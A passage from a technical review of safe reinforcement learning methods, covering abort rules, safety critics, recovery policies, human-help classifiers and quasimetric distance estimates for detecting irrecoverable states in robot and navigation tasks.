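Step 5 is a rough test for an irrecoverable state, because an agent with a poor reset policy will fail N times in a row just as a stuck one will. Early in training, for instance, both the escapable and the inescapable hazards in REVERSAL-BENCH could produce N failures. A larger N reduces unnecessary calls but leaves a stuck agent where it is for longer.

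Eysenbach and colleagues interpret Q_reset as the probability of getting back, which again requires no discounting and a reward of 1 only for a successful return. In their robot simulations, γ was 0.99 and the reset reward was a graded score between 0 and 1 at every step, so values could range from 0 to nearly 100. Suppose the score is 0 until the agent is back and 1 from then on. A threshold of 10 allows states up to 229 steps from the start, while a threshold of 80 allows only those within 22 steps. A strict threshold therefore keeps the agent near the start as well as out of danger, which again confuses F with D. The graded score can also cause the opposite error, because an agent permanently stuck where the score stays at 0.15 has a value of 15, which is above a threshold of 10.

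The early aborts worked well in a small grid world with squares the agent could not leave. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a variant with two equally rewarding goals, one of which was a trap, frequent aborts next to the trap kept the agent out of it.

*Leave no Trace* also reports tests on simulated robots. In "pusher", an arm pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of reach. In "cliff cheetah", a running robot can jump off a 14-metre cliff. The baseline agent was reset after every episode, as is usual. The pusher learned somewhat more slowly than the baseline but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many resets as the baseline and ended with a much higher reward. The paper attributes this to the baseline agent wasting exploration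 time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting for the next reset.

Some of this saving would occur without the warnings, because any agent that can return to its starting state by itself will need fewer manual resets than one that a person resets every time. Varying the threshold shows more clearly what the aborts contribute. In both tasks, lower thresholds led to more manual resets. On the pusher, raising Q_min to 80 gave nearly the same reward with 33% fewer resets.

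The number of return attempts, N, also had a large effect. With one attempt, the pusher used 64% fewer manual resets than the baseline. Allowing four attempts cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, with a loss of less than 25% of the reward. On the cheetah, extra attempts brought manual resets close to zero without reducing reward. But N is part of the rule for calling a person, so raising it lowers the number of calls even if the agent gets stuck just as often. Manual resets measure human work and are only an indirect measure of how often the agent entered an irrecoverable state. The results are medians over whichever of the five random seeds solved the task, so they exclude any failed runs.

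As the reset policy improves, Q_reset rises in more states and the agent is allowed to go further from the start. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to train a robot to insert a peg into a hole. The reset policy learned to insert the peg, and the task policy learned to remove it. Early in training, episodes were aborted when the peg was barely out of the hole, so inserting it was easy. As the reset policy got better, the aborts happened further from the hole and insertion became harder. A second agent practised only insertion, with a person removing the peg after every episode, and it never improved.

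### Optimistic and pessimistic aborts

Early in training, Q_reset is little more than a guess in most states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, a set of Q-functions that start from different random weights. An ensemble gives several values for each action, and there are three obvious rules for comparing them with the threshold:

- The optimistic rule aborts only if every value is below Q_min.
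- The "realist" rule aborts if their mean is below Q_min.
- The pessimistic rule aborts if any value is below Q_min.

If five networks output 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.4, the optimistic agent continues because it uses the highest value, 0.6. The agent that uses the mean, 0.34, aborts, as does the pessimistic agent, which uses the lowest value, 0.1.

In the grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. The other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds, likely because the grid world's values are stored in a table, where an action's value changes only when the agent tries it. If a low initial guess is enough to block an action, the agent never collects the experience that would correct the guess. An optimistic agent keeps trying the action until all five values have fallen, so it needs some manual resets but blocks far fewer harmless squares.

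On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to resets or reward. *Leave no Trace* suggests that the main benefit of an ensemble is less biased predictions in new states, regardless of how much risk the rule allows, and that networks may generalise better across continuous states than a table. The results for different ensemble sizes fit this suggestion. On the pusher, an agent with a single network failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets, so it probably did not err only on the side of caution. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, solved the task and needed slightly fewer resets as they grew.

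### Estimating the chance of failure

Returning all the way to the start is often more than safety requires. A robot that has carried a cup across a room is not in danger just because it is far from where it began. A safety critic leaves out the return and estimates the probability of a stated failure, such as a fall. The designer supplies a signal I(s), which is 1 if the agent has failed in state s and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the run. The Bellman equation is

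Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. In words, the value is 1 if the agent has already failed, and otherwise it is the discounted average of the values that may follow. With γ = 1, this is the probability that the policy will ever fail. Dead-end discovery estimates the same kind of probability, but for the best possible policy.

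With γ below 1, a failure k steps away counts only γᵏ. The table shows what this does to three situations.

| Situation | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure in 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Certain failure in 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1% risk of failure at every step, for ever | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9 and an alarm threshold of 0.2, the alarm goes off 15 steps before an inevitable failure. If the agent's last chance to escape was 20 steps before the failure, the alarm comes five steps too late.

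Removing the discount does not solve the problem. With γ = 1, an agent that slips on 1% of its steps is sure to fail eventually, so every state has a value of 1, whether it is at a cliff edge or in an open field. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) shows a similar effect in maps of its critics for navigation tasks. A higher γ made the estimated risk rise more gradually around obstacles, which gave more information about what lay ahead. When γ was too high, the estimated risk spread so far that safe and unsafe states became hard to distinguish.

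### Filtering actions

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use the critic to filter actions. Their method, SQRL, first pre-trains the agent and the critic on an easier version of the task, in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then fine-tunes the agent on the real task. At each step during fine-tuning, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated failure probability above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none are left, it takes the least risky candidate. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode.

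The critic needs examples of failure in pre-training, but data from an unsafe early policy would make its risk estimates too high, because a safe action looks dangerous when the agent follows it with an unsafe one. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which the filter was already active. In these runs, the agent also picks actions with an estimated risk just below ε, because data near the boundary are the most useful for locating it.

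Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted failure probability within ε, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact for everything the agent has experienced, and pre-training must cover everything the agent will meet in fine-tuning. Every non-failure state must also have some action that can lead to another non-failure state. The car one metre from the curb violates this last assumption, because just before the impact no action can avoid the curb. The proof therefore doesn't cover many of the states a warning system is supposed to detect.

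SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In one, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safe route. In another, a four-legged robot called Minitaur that has learned to run at 0.3 metres per second must reach 0.4. In the third, a robot hand has to turn a cube without dropping it. The main baseline was SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm, without a safety critic. During fine-tuning, the SQRL agent fell on 1% of runs on the bridge task. The Minitaur fell on about 5% of runs with SQRL and roughly three times as many with SAC. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods tested, but SAC became better at turning it. These rates do not include failures during pre-training.

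The threshold ε worked as intended, with the agent walking around the lava at 0.05 and risking the bridge at 0.2. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares such critics with the true answer on a double integrator, a point mass that the agent controls by acceleration. SQRL's critic found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

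### Handing over to a recovery policy

An agent that filters its own actions has to learn the task and stay safe with a single policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues use two. The task policy is trained only to maximize the task reward, and the recovery policy only to reduce the estimated risk. Whenever the task policy proposes an action with a risk above the threshold, the recovery policy acts in its place. The recovery policy doesn't have to return the agent to the start, as the reset policy in *Leave no Trace* does, and the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

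Before the agent starts on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of failure. In the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where an arm must pull a block from among others without toppling any, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this training did much more harm than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards.

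The task policy also has to learn that proposing risky actions is unproductive. So when the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, the algorithm stores the result as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks and a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The baselines included SQRL and several methods that add a penalty for risk to the task objective, and most of them used the same safety critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the real robot, where each method had three runs.

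A ratio like this can favour an overly cautious agent. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. Such caution doesn't seem to explain Recovery RL's scores, because when successes are counted separately, it succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, in every simulated task but one.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had given a warning but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the warning could be used to call a human instead. Its usefulness would depend on how often the critic gives false warnings. The result doesn't show that these are rare, because a critic that kept the recovery policy in control almost all the time would also have it in control at nearly every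 violation.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Any critic makes errors, and underestimating risk can cause accidents. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train their critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to the training objective that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data. The two effects largely cancel out for familiar actions, so the overestimate is greatest where the policy departs from what the agent has tried. Killian and colleagues later used a related penalty on hospital records. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* points out that this approach makes the estimate cautious on average but doesn't guarantee that it is cautious for any particular state.

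In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' algorithm, the designer sets a limit χ on the share of episodes that may end in failure. The algorithm converts χ into a risk threshold for single actions and tightens the threshold if the previous round had many failures. In the practical version, the agent draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it passes the threshold. χ would then influence behaviour mainly as a constraint in training the policy. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in one update, which lets Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on the failure probability of each new policy.

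The five simulated tasks were steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. The baselines included an unconstrained learner and an ensemble safety critic adapted from *Leave no Trace*. The conservative critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. The ensemble also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

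The agent still failed quite a few times with χ set to 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's large errors early in training, which their bounds don't precisely account for. The agent also learned the task more slowly under stricter limits. The comparison used only four random seeds.

### Whose failure the critic predicts

A safety critic estimates the risk of failure under a particular policy, and a state can be dangerous for one policy but safe for another. Suppose a narrow road takes ten steps to drive. A learner has a 5% chance of leaving the road at each step, and an instructor with dual controls has a 0.1% chance. For the whole road, a critic trained on the learner's policy would estimate a risk of 0.40, and one trained on the instructor's would estimate 0.01. If the learner must avoid any risk above 0.1, using its own critic rules out the road,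 and it never gets to practise there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that a critic of the task policy mistakes safe states for dead-ends. Its main target is Recovery RL, whose critic it describes as estimating the risk of a task policy that is still untrained when the critic learns from recorded data. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead describe their critic as estimating the risk of the combined policy, in which the recovery policy takes over when the risk is high. This risk should be lower than that of the task policy alone, but it still depends on the task policy, and a clumsy one can still make a harmless state look dangerous.

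The 2023 method uses the same two policies as Recovery RL, but its critic estimates the risk of the recovery policy alone, and the recovery policy learns to minimise that estimate. If the critic and the recovery policy both learn successfully, the critic gives the lowest achievable risk. At the same threshold, the agent is then allowed to explore everything that a critic of the task policy would allow, and usually more.

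If the environment is deterministic and the value estimates are exact, the lowest achievable discounted risk of failure separates dead-ends from safe states. This value is 0 in every safe state. If failure always follows within H steps of entering a dead-end, any action that leads into one has a value of at least γᴴ, so blocking all actions at or above that threshold keeps the agent out. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the threshold is about 0.12. When gusts of wind or slippery floors add a small unavoidable risk, safe states have positive values too, and the gap between them and the dead-ends narrows or disappears.

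As in the hospital studies, learning the lowest risk from recorded data can produce estimates that are far too favourable for actions missing from the data. The 2023 method trains the critic without evaluating such actions, but lets the recovery policy try them when all the recorded actions look dangerous, since an untried action might work.

The paper compares the methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with areas that the robot must not enter. Entering one counted as a violation and ended the episode. The table shows violations during training and the reward of the trained agent.

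| Environment | Violations: SAC | Violations: Recovery RL | Violations: 2023 method | Reward: SAC | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

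In the three middle rows, Recovery RL lost more than half of the reward, while the 2023 method lost little or none and had fewer violations. In DoggoGoal1, which uses a four-legged robot, the 2023 method instead had more violations during training and earned no more reward. After training, the 2023 method was safer than Recovery RL in three environments and less safe in two, including CarGoal1, where it violated the constraint in 9.1% of test episodes, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

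The clearest evidence for the paper's argument comes from a test that attached each method's critic and recovery policy to an already trained SAC policy. Recovery RL overruled the SAC policy on 42% to 99% of steps, depending on the environment, compared with 1% to 78% for the 2023 method. In DynamicEnv, Recovery RL intervened on 67% of steps and earned a reward of 1.9, while the 2023 method intervened on 24% and earned 18.8. Both methods kept violations rare, so many of Recovery RL's interventions there were unnecessary. The new method's developers ran the comparison and chose the thresholds for both methods to make them similarly safe.

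The violation counts also leave out the failures in the two million recorded steps used to pretrain the critics, though those failures would cost money on a real robot. Half of the steps came from training SAC and half from random actions, which the researchers added because SAC's failures were too similar.

A critic of the recovery policy lets the agent go right up to the last point from which a near-perfect recovery is possible, a practical drawback that the paper does not discuss at length. If the recovery policy is slightly worse than the critic's estimate, the agent has no margin for error. A task-policy critic's excessive caution happens to provide such a margin, but it greatly reduces reward.

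### Asking a person for help

All of these agents learn about failure from a signal in the environment, and SQRL needs that signal at every step. A robot that has pushed a cup off a table may get no signal, and may spend hours reaching for the cup on the floor. In *When to Ask for Help*, a person supplies the missing information. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier that estimates whether the agent can still get from the current state back to its starting conditions. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks for help. The person then resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has visited since the last reset.

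The person only has to label a few states in each run. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so each run has at most one point where it changes from reversible to irreversible. The person can find that point with a binary search. They label the middle state, then repeat the procedure on the second half of the run if the agent could still have recovered from that state, or on the first half if it couldn't. A run of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels.

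PAINT also changes the task's value function by giving the agent a constant reward of R_min − ε at every step once it enters an irreversible state. Here R_min is the lowest reward the task can give, and ε is a small positive number. The value of being stuck is then (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ), which is lower than the value of any other state because no other sequence of rewards is as bad. This avoids the earlier problem that large enough penalties for actions can always outweigh a one-off penalty for entering a trap.

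In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not climb out of, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps, or about eight per 500-step episode, while SQRL needed a label at every step. In two manipulation tasks, moving a mug on a table and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets over about three million steps. *Leave no Trace* needed far more resets, although it uses no labels. On a running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT needed around 750 resets, about as many as a version that was told at every step whether it was stuck.

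In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. *When to Ask for Help* describes this as an advantage, since the wrongly marked places are useless for the task and the agent saves time by avoiding them. But these errors would badly mislead anyone who used the classifier to find out where a robot can get stuck.

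The opposite error can occur when the dangers come late in training. Until the agent meets an irreversible state, every label is "reversible", so the classifier has no examples from which to learn to predict anything else. The agent may then get stuck for the first time without asking for help. The scheme also relies on a person who can look at any recorded moment and tell whether recovery was still possible, which is easy with a cup on the floor but was the central difficulty with patients in intensive care.

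### What an abort hides

An agent has to encounter a danger, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid that danger. Eysenbach and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent that learns from scratch with only a failure signal cannot avoid every failure. SQRL and Recovery RL move most failures to a simulator or a supervised session. This protects the robot only to the extent that the dangers there resemble the ones it will meet later.

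When a warning makes an agent abort, the agent does not take the proposed action, so there is no outcome to show whether the warning was correct. In *Leave no Trace*, the return attempt after an abort tests whether the agent can get back from the state where it stopped, but does not directly test the state it was about to enter.

The errors that survive this process are mostly false alarms. If the agent underestimates an action's risk, it takes the action and experience corrects the estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it aborts and doesn't get the experience that would correct the error. Suppose an action has a true failure risk of 5%, and the agent gives it up for good once more than 20% of its tries have failed. A single failure in the first four tries is enough, so the agent would give up about 19% of such actions this way (1 − 0.95⁴), even though their risk is only a quarter of the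 limit. With a neural network, the estimate can still change after the agent stops taking the action, because experience elsewhere also affects it, but that experience can raise the estimate as well as lower it.

If the recovery policy takes over and no failure follows, it may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. The recorded run looks the same in both cases. Recovery RL's critic learns from such runs, and as the recovery policy improves, fewer of them end in failure, so the critic's estimates of the risk of failure fall. These lower estimates are right for the two policies together. But if an engineer later removed the recovery policy and kept the critic to warn of danger, the estimates would be too low for the task policy alone.

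Some of the methods include partial remedies. Recovery RL keeps its recorded violations in the critic's training data so that examples of failure do not disappear as the agent gets safer. SQRL seeks out actions just under its threshold. In the maze, after the classifier flags a state, PAINT lets the agent continue with random actions until the episode ends. Without this extra exploration, the agent learned noticeably more slowly because it saw fewer and less varied irreversible states.

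PAINT can do this because little more can go wrong once an agent is stuck. For alarms that come before the damage, the equivalent would be to ignore a small random share of them wherever failures do little harm. If an engineer ignored 50 out of 1,000 alarms in a simulator and 40 of those 50 runs ended without a failure, then about 80% of the alarms were false for that policy. Success in the other 950 runs would not show whether their alarms were false, because the engineer acted on them.

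## Measuring how hard a state is to reach

Most of the warning signals so far estimate a probability, either of failing or of getting back. They don't measure how long the way back is, and a robot that needs 3,000 steps to return to its charging station may run out of battery first, even if the route is safe. A goal-conditioned value function can estimate this distance. It takes a goal g as a second input, so the same network can estimate the number of steps from the charging station to a state and the number from that state back.

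### From values to steps

The simplest reward for this purpose is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, with γ = 1. V(s, g) is then minus the expected number of steps from s to g. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) uses this reward to plan routes through buildings. However, any chance of never reaching the goal makes the expected number of steps infinite. F gets a value of −40 and D gets minus infinity, so the two no longer look alike, but a state with a 0.1% risk of a trap also gets minus infinity.

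The alternative is a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor below 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call the best achievable value under this reward the reachability of g from s:

R(s; g) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps until arrival, and γᴺ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives. If the agent always arrives after the same number of steps, then N = log V / log γ. The table applies this formula with γ = 0.99 and shows how N changes if the true value is 0.02 higher or lower than the estimate.

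| Estimated V | Steps | Steps if V is 0.02 higher | Steps if V is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 51 | 48 | 54 |
| 0.20 | 160 | 151 | 171 |
| 0.05 | 298 | 265 | 349 |
| 0.02 | 389 | 320 | infinite |

Distance estimates are least precise for far states. With γ = 0.99, each extra step lowers the value by 1%, which is 0.006 when V is 0.6 but 0.0005 when V is 0.05. Beyond about 390 steps, an error of 0.02 can make a reachable state look unreachable. Raising γ to 0.999 extends that limit to about 3,900 steps but makes the estimates for near states less precise. With the same error, a state 51 steps away could appear to be anywhere from 30 to 72 steps away.

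The formula also gives a misleading step count when arrival is uncertain. If the agent has a 60% chance of arriving immediately and otherwise never arrives, V is 0.6 and the formula gives 51 steps with γ = 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues show that with γ = 1, reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving, so a second value function with γ = 1 can help separate the chance of arriving from the time it takes. Suppose a policy has a value of 0.3 with γ = 0.99 and 0.5 with γ = 1. Half of its runs arrive, and those that do have an average discount of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which corresponds to about 51 steps. Both values must come from the same policy, because the policy that arrives fastest may not be the one most likely to arrive.

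Even if the agent always reaches the state, a step count computed from the discounted value is misleading when the arrival time varies. An agent that takes 10 steps on half of its runs and 290 on the other half needs 150 steps on average, but its discounted value converts to 73 steps.

Eysenbach and colleagues avoid much of this problem by estimating the whole distribution of arrival times. Their network outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, and the last bin covers every distance of N steps or more, including infinity. In the Bellman update, the target at the goal puts all the probability in the bin for zero steps. Elsewhere, the target is the next state's distribution shifted one bin to the right. If the goal is unreachable, repeated updates push all the probability into the last bin. If the agent had a 60% chance of arriving almost immediately and a 40% chance of never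 arriving, the distribution would put 60% near zero and 40% in the last bin, which distinguishes this case from a certain walk of 51 steps.

An ordinary network cannot output minus infinity, and Eysenbach and colleagues had trouble training one with clipped values. Without the distribution, their navigation agent did worse than one that acted randomly. The last bin still combines very distant goals with unreachable ones, so it is informative about recovery only if N is larger than the number of steps any plausible recovery would take.

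### Distances with a direction

A robot can fall into a pit in one step but need 200 steps to climb out, or be unable to climb out at all. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. A monitor needs to measure the return distance, which is the distance from the current state to an acceptable one. This distance is infinite if the current state is irrecoverable.

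Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, build this asymmetry into the network. A quasimetric is a distance d that is never negative, is zero from any state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality,

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z),

but need not be the same in both directions. They prove that −V\*, the lowest achievable cost of getting from one state to another, is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is −V\* for some environment. The cost under a weaker policy may not be one. If a clumsy policy takes 5 steps from A to B and 5 from B to C, but wanders for 50 when someone asks it to go from A to C, its costs violate the triangle inequality.

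The inequality implies that if the agent is trapped at x, meaning it cannot get home, then it is also trapped at every state y it can reach from x. Otherwise, it could get home from x by going through y. So one reliable route from x to any recoverable state proves that x is recoverable.

Wang and colleagues' method, QRL, learns the distance between states by making the distances between random pairs as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step no greater than the step's cost. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states then can't exceed the cost of any recorded path between them, just as two objects joined by several chains can be pulled apart only as far as the shortest chain allows. With enough data, the learned distance equals the cost of the shortest path.

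When no recorded path connects two states, only the network's tendency to generalise limits the distance between them, which is the right behaviour for a trap. However, QRL gives less weight to distances that are already large, to keep training stable, so an unreachable goal presumably ends up with a large finite distance that depends on this weighting. An engineer would have to use known cases to find the distance above which a goal should be treated as unreachable.

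QRL also assumes that the environment is deterministic. If an agent in D once made the risky step successfully, the data contain a one-step transition from D to the goal, and QRL would set the distance to about 1. The 86.5% of attempts that ended in the trap would not raise this distance, because a recorded step can only shorten a path. A warning system that relied on it could therefore miss that the goal is hard to reach from D.

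Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided position and speed into a 160-by-160 grid of states so they could compute the true distances, and trained every method on recordings of random driving. The table gives average scores over all starting states, where 100 is the score of a planner that knows the full dynamics.

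| Method, trained for many goals | Top of the hill | Nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's rule with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Planner using only recorded steps | 69.2 | 75.9 |

Using a symmetric distance did not lower the score for reaching the top, but it lowered the score for the other goals by 12 points. Driving scores are a weak test of a distance, however, because an agent can drive well if it knows only which neighbouring state is closer to the goal. Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored as well as QRL, even though its maps of the estimated values missed finer details that QRL captured. A monitor that raises an alarm when the way home exceeds 300 steps needs an accurate estimate of the distance itself.

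Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise states from the same run, did poorly because it estimates distances for the policy that produced the data, here a random driver. Such a distance can be very large even for a state that a competent driver would leave in a few seconds. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation in earlier contrastive methods. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) tries to keep the advantages of both approaches. It first estimates distances from whole recorded runs, which works over long horizons, and then imposes constraints that move the estimates towards the shortest path.

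### Learning which movements are possible

A recorded step constrains the distance only along the movement the agent made. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) adds information about the movements it could have made. The paper's method, ReQRL, is meant for systems such as a car, which cannot slide sideways but can shift sideways by turning, driving forwards, turning back and reversing. In the paper's simplified model, if each of these four moves lasts Δt, the car moves sideways by (Δt)². A rule based only on the directions available at one instant does not account for this displacement.

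ReQRL fits a linear model of the dynamics to the recordings and uses it to estimate every displacement that k actions in a row could produce. It requires the estimated distance to the goal to fall by exactly k steps along the best of these displacements. To handle walls, ReQRL separately maps all the places in the recordings, treats the map's edge as the boundary, and discourages distance estimates that get smaller towards the outside.

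Yamada and colleagues tested ReQRL on OGBench, a set of simulated mazes for different robots. The fairest comparison is with EikHiQRL, an earlier quasimetric method that has the same kind of network and policy but assumes that the agent moves equally easily in all directions. In a large maze, a humanoid robot trained only on short recorded runs reached the goal in 89% of episodes with ReQRL and 63% with EikHiQRL. In the largest maze, with a simulated car trained on recordings of ordinary navigation, the rates were 60% and 13%. Robots trained with ReQRL also touched the walls less. In a medium maze, a four-legged robot trained on exploratory data touched a wall on 1% of steps with ReQRL, compared with 13% with EikHiQRL and 21% with QRL.

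However, a method called GAS, which plans over a graph, did better than ReQRL on exploratory data in a large maze with the four-legged robot, by 92% to 83%. These rates depend on both the policy and the distances, so they are evidence that the distances are useful for steering, but they don't measure how many steps the distances are off. The map of the walls is also a concern for a monitor, because a doorway that no robot has used lies outside the map and ReQRL treats it as part of the wall.

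### False shortcuts

Estimated distances are most reliable over short ranges, so *Search on the Replay Buffer* uses only the short ones. The algorithm connects two states that the agent has already visited whenever the estimated distance between them is below a limit. A standard shortest-path search then finds a chain of waypoints, and the agent moves from one to the next.

The danger is that the network wrongly places two distant states close together. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a "wormhole", because the planned route assumes that the agent can jump between them. Such errors matter even if they are rare. With 1,000 stored states there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so an error in one pair out of 10,000 creates about 100 false connections. The search will pick out these connections because it looks for the shortest route. Quasimetric networks can have the same problem, since under the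 triangle inequality one distance that is too short lowers the estimate for every route that could use it.

A false shortcut could also make a trap look escapable. If a robot is in a pit and the network underestimates the distance to a spot on the rim, the graph contains a route home through that spot, even if every other distance along the route is correct.

To reduce the problem, Eysenbach and colleagues train several networks and combine their estimates. Using the longest distance worked about as well as using the average. In simulated houses, where the agent saw only images, the ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. The full method reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success of all the earlier methods fell quickly with distance. In 22 houses that the agent had not seen in training, it reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and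 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the same policy reached less than 20% of goals 10 steps away and almost none 20 steps away.

They also tested the distances more directly, by checking whether the policy succeeded more often on goals that the network placed nearby. Their distances predicted success better than those of SPTM, an earlier method with a similar search, with a 22% higher area under the precision-recall curve. SPTM learns its distances from a random policy, so those distances do not describe what the trained agent can do.

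### Impossible targets

When an agent plans over states it has visited, every waypoint is a real state. Many agents instead use a generative model to propose targets, and the model sometimes proposes one that the agent can never reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targets that are not states of the environment from real states that the agent cannot reach from its current state.

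Their test game shows the difference between states that can never be reached and states that become unreachable. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield, in either order, and then defeat a monster, while avoiding lava. It cannot put an item down again. An image with no agent in it cannot be reached from any state. An image of the agent without the sword shows a valid state at the start of the game, but that state becomes unreachable once the agent picks up the sword. The agent must make this permanent change to win, so an infinite return distance is not necessarily bad.

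To reject such targets, Zhao and colleagues train an evaluator that estimates a distribution over how many steps the agent's policy will take to reach a target. The update computes a state's estimate by adding one step to the estimate for the next state. If the target is unreachable, the estimate keeps rising until all the probability is in the distribution's last bin.

This only works if the evaluator trains on unreachable targets, and the usual training method, hindsight relabelling, excludes most of them. It takes a state that the agent reached later in a run and treats it as the goal. If every training goal is chosen this way, the evaluator has no examples of failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore add states from other runs and targets from the generative model. In most experiments, each of these made up a quarter of the training goals, and the other half came from the same run.

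Agents trained on 50 versions of the game and were tested on new ones, with 20 repetitions. The generative model of one planning agent, Skipper, produced non-existent states about 3% of the time and currently unreachable ones about 5% of the time. Adding the evaluator reduced the errors in Skipper's estimated distances for both kinds of state. Skipper also chose fewer impossible targets and won more often on new versions. The game is small enough to compute the true distances, so these results test the estimates themselves. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined single steps, by discarding those whose result could not be reached in one step.

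Value estimates can also help choose practice goals, since an agent learns little from goals that are impossible or already easy. Pitis and colleagues (2020) use a value cutoff to exclude goals that look unachievable. With γ = 0.99, a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude goals more than 298 steps away as well as goals that the agent has less than a 5% chance of reaching. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) instead favour goals for which an ensemble of value functions gives differing estimates. The estimates tend to be consistently high for goals the agent has mastered and consistently low for goals far beyond its ability, so differing estimates suggest a goal of intermediate difficulty.

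### Counting the options that an action removes

A task value depends only on what affects the task. If a robot breaks a vase on the shortest path to its goal, the value goes up because the robot is now closer to the goal. Krakovna and colleagues study penalties for such side effects, and the measures they use could also serve as diagnostics.

Each measure compares the current state s with a baseline state b. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; b), so with γ = 1 it is 0 if the agent can certainly restore the baseline and 1 if it cannot do so at all. It is equally high for a small and a large loss. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states x:

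d(s; b) = average over x of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

An example with vases shows how the two differ. Suppose a robot can move freely around a room with ten vases, and nothing else can change. There are 2¹⁰ combinations of broken and intact vases, and each time the robot breaks one, it halves the number it can still reach. In the last row, a robot in the same room drives down a ramp and needs 300 steps to get back up by another route.

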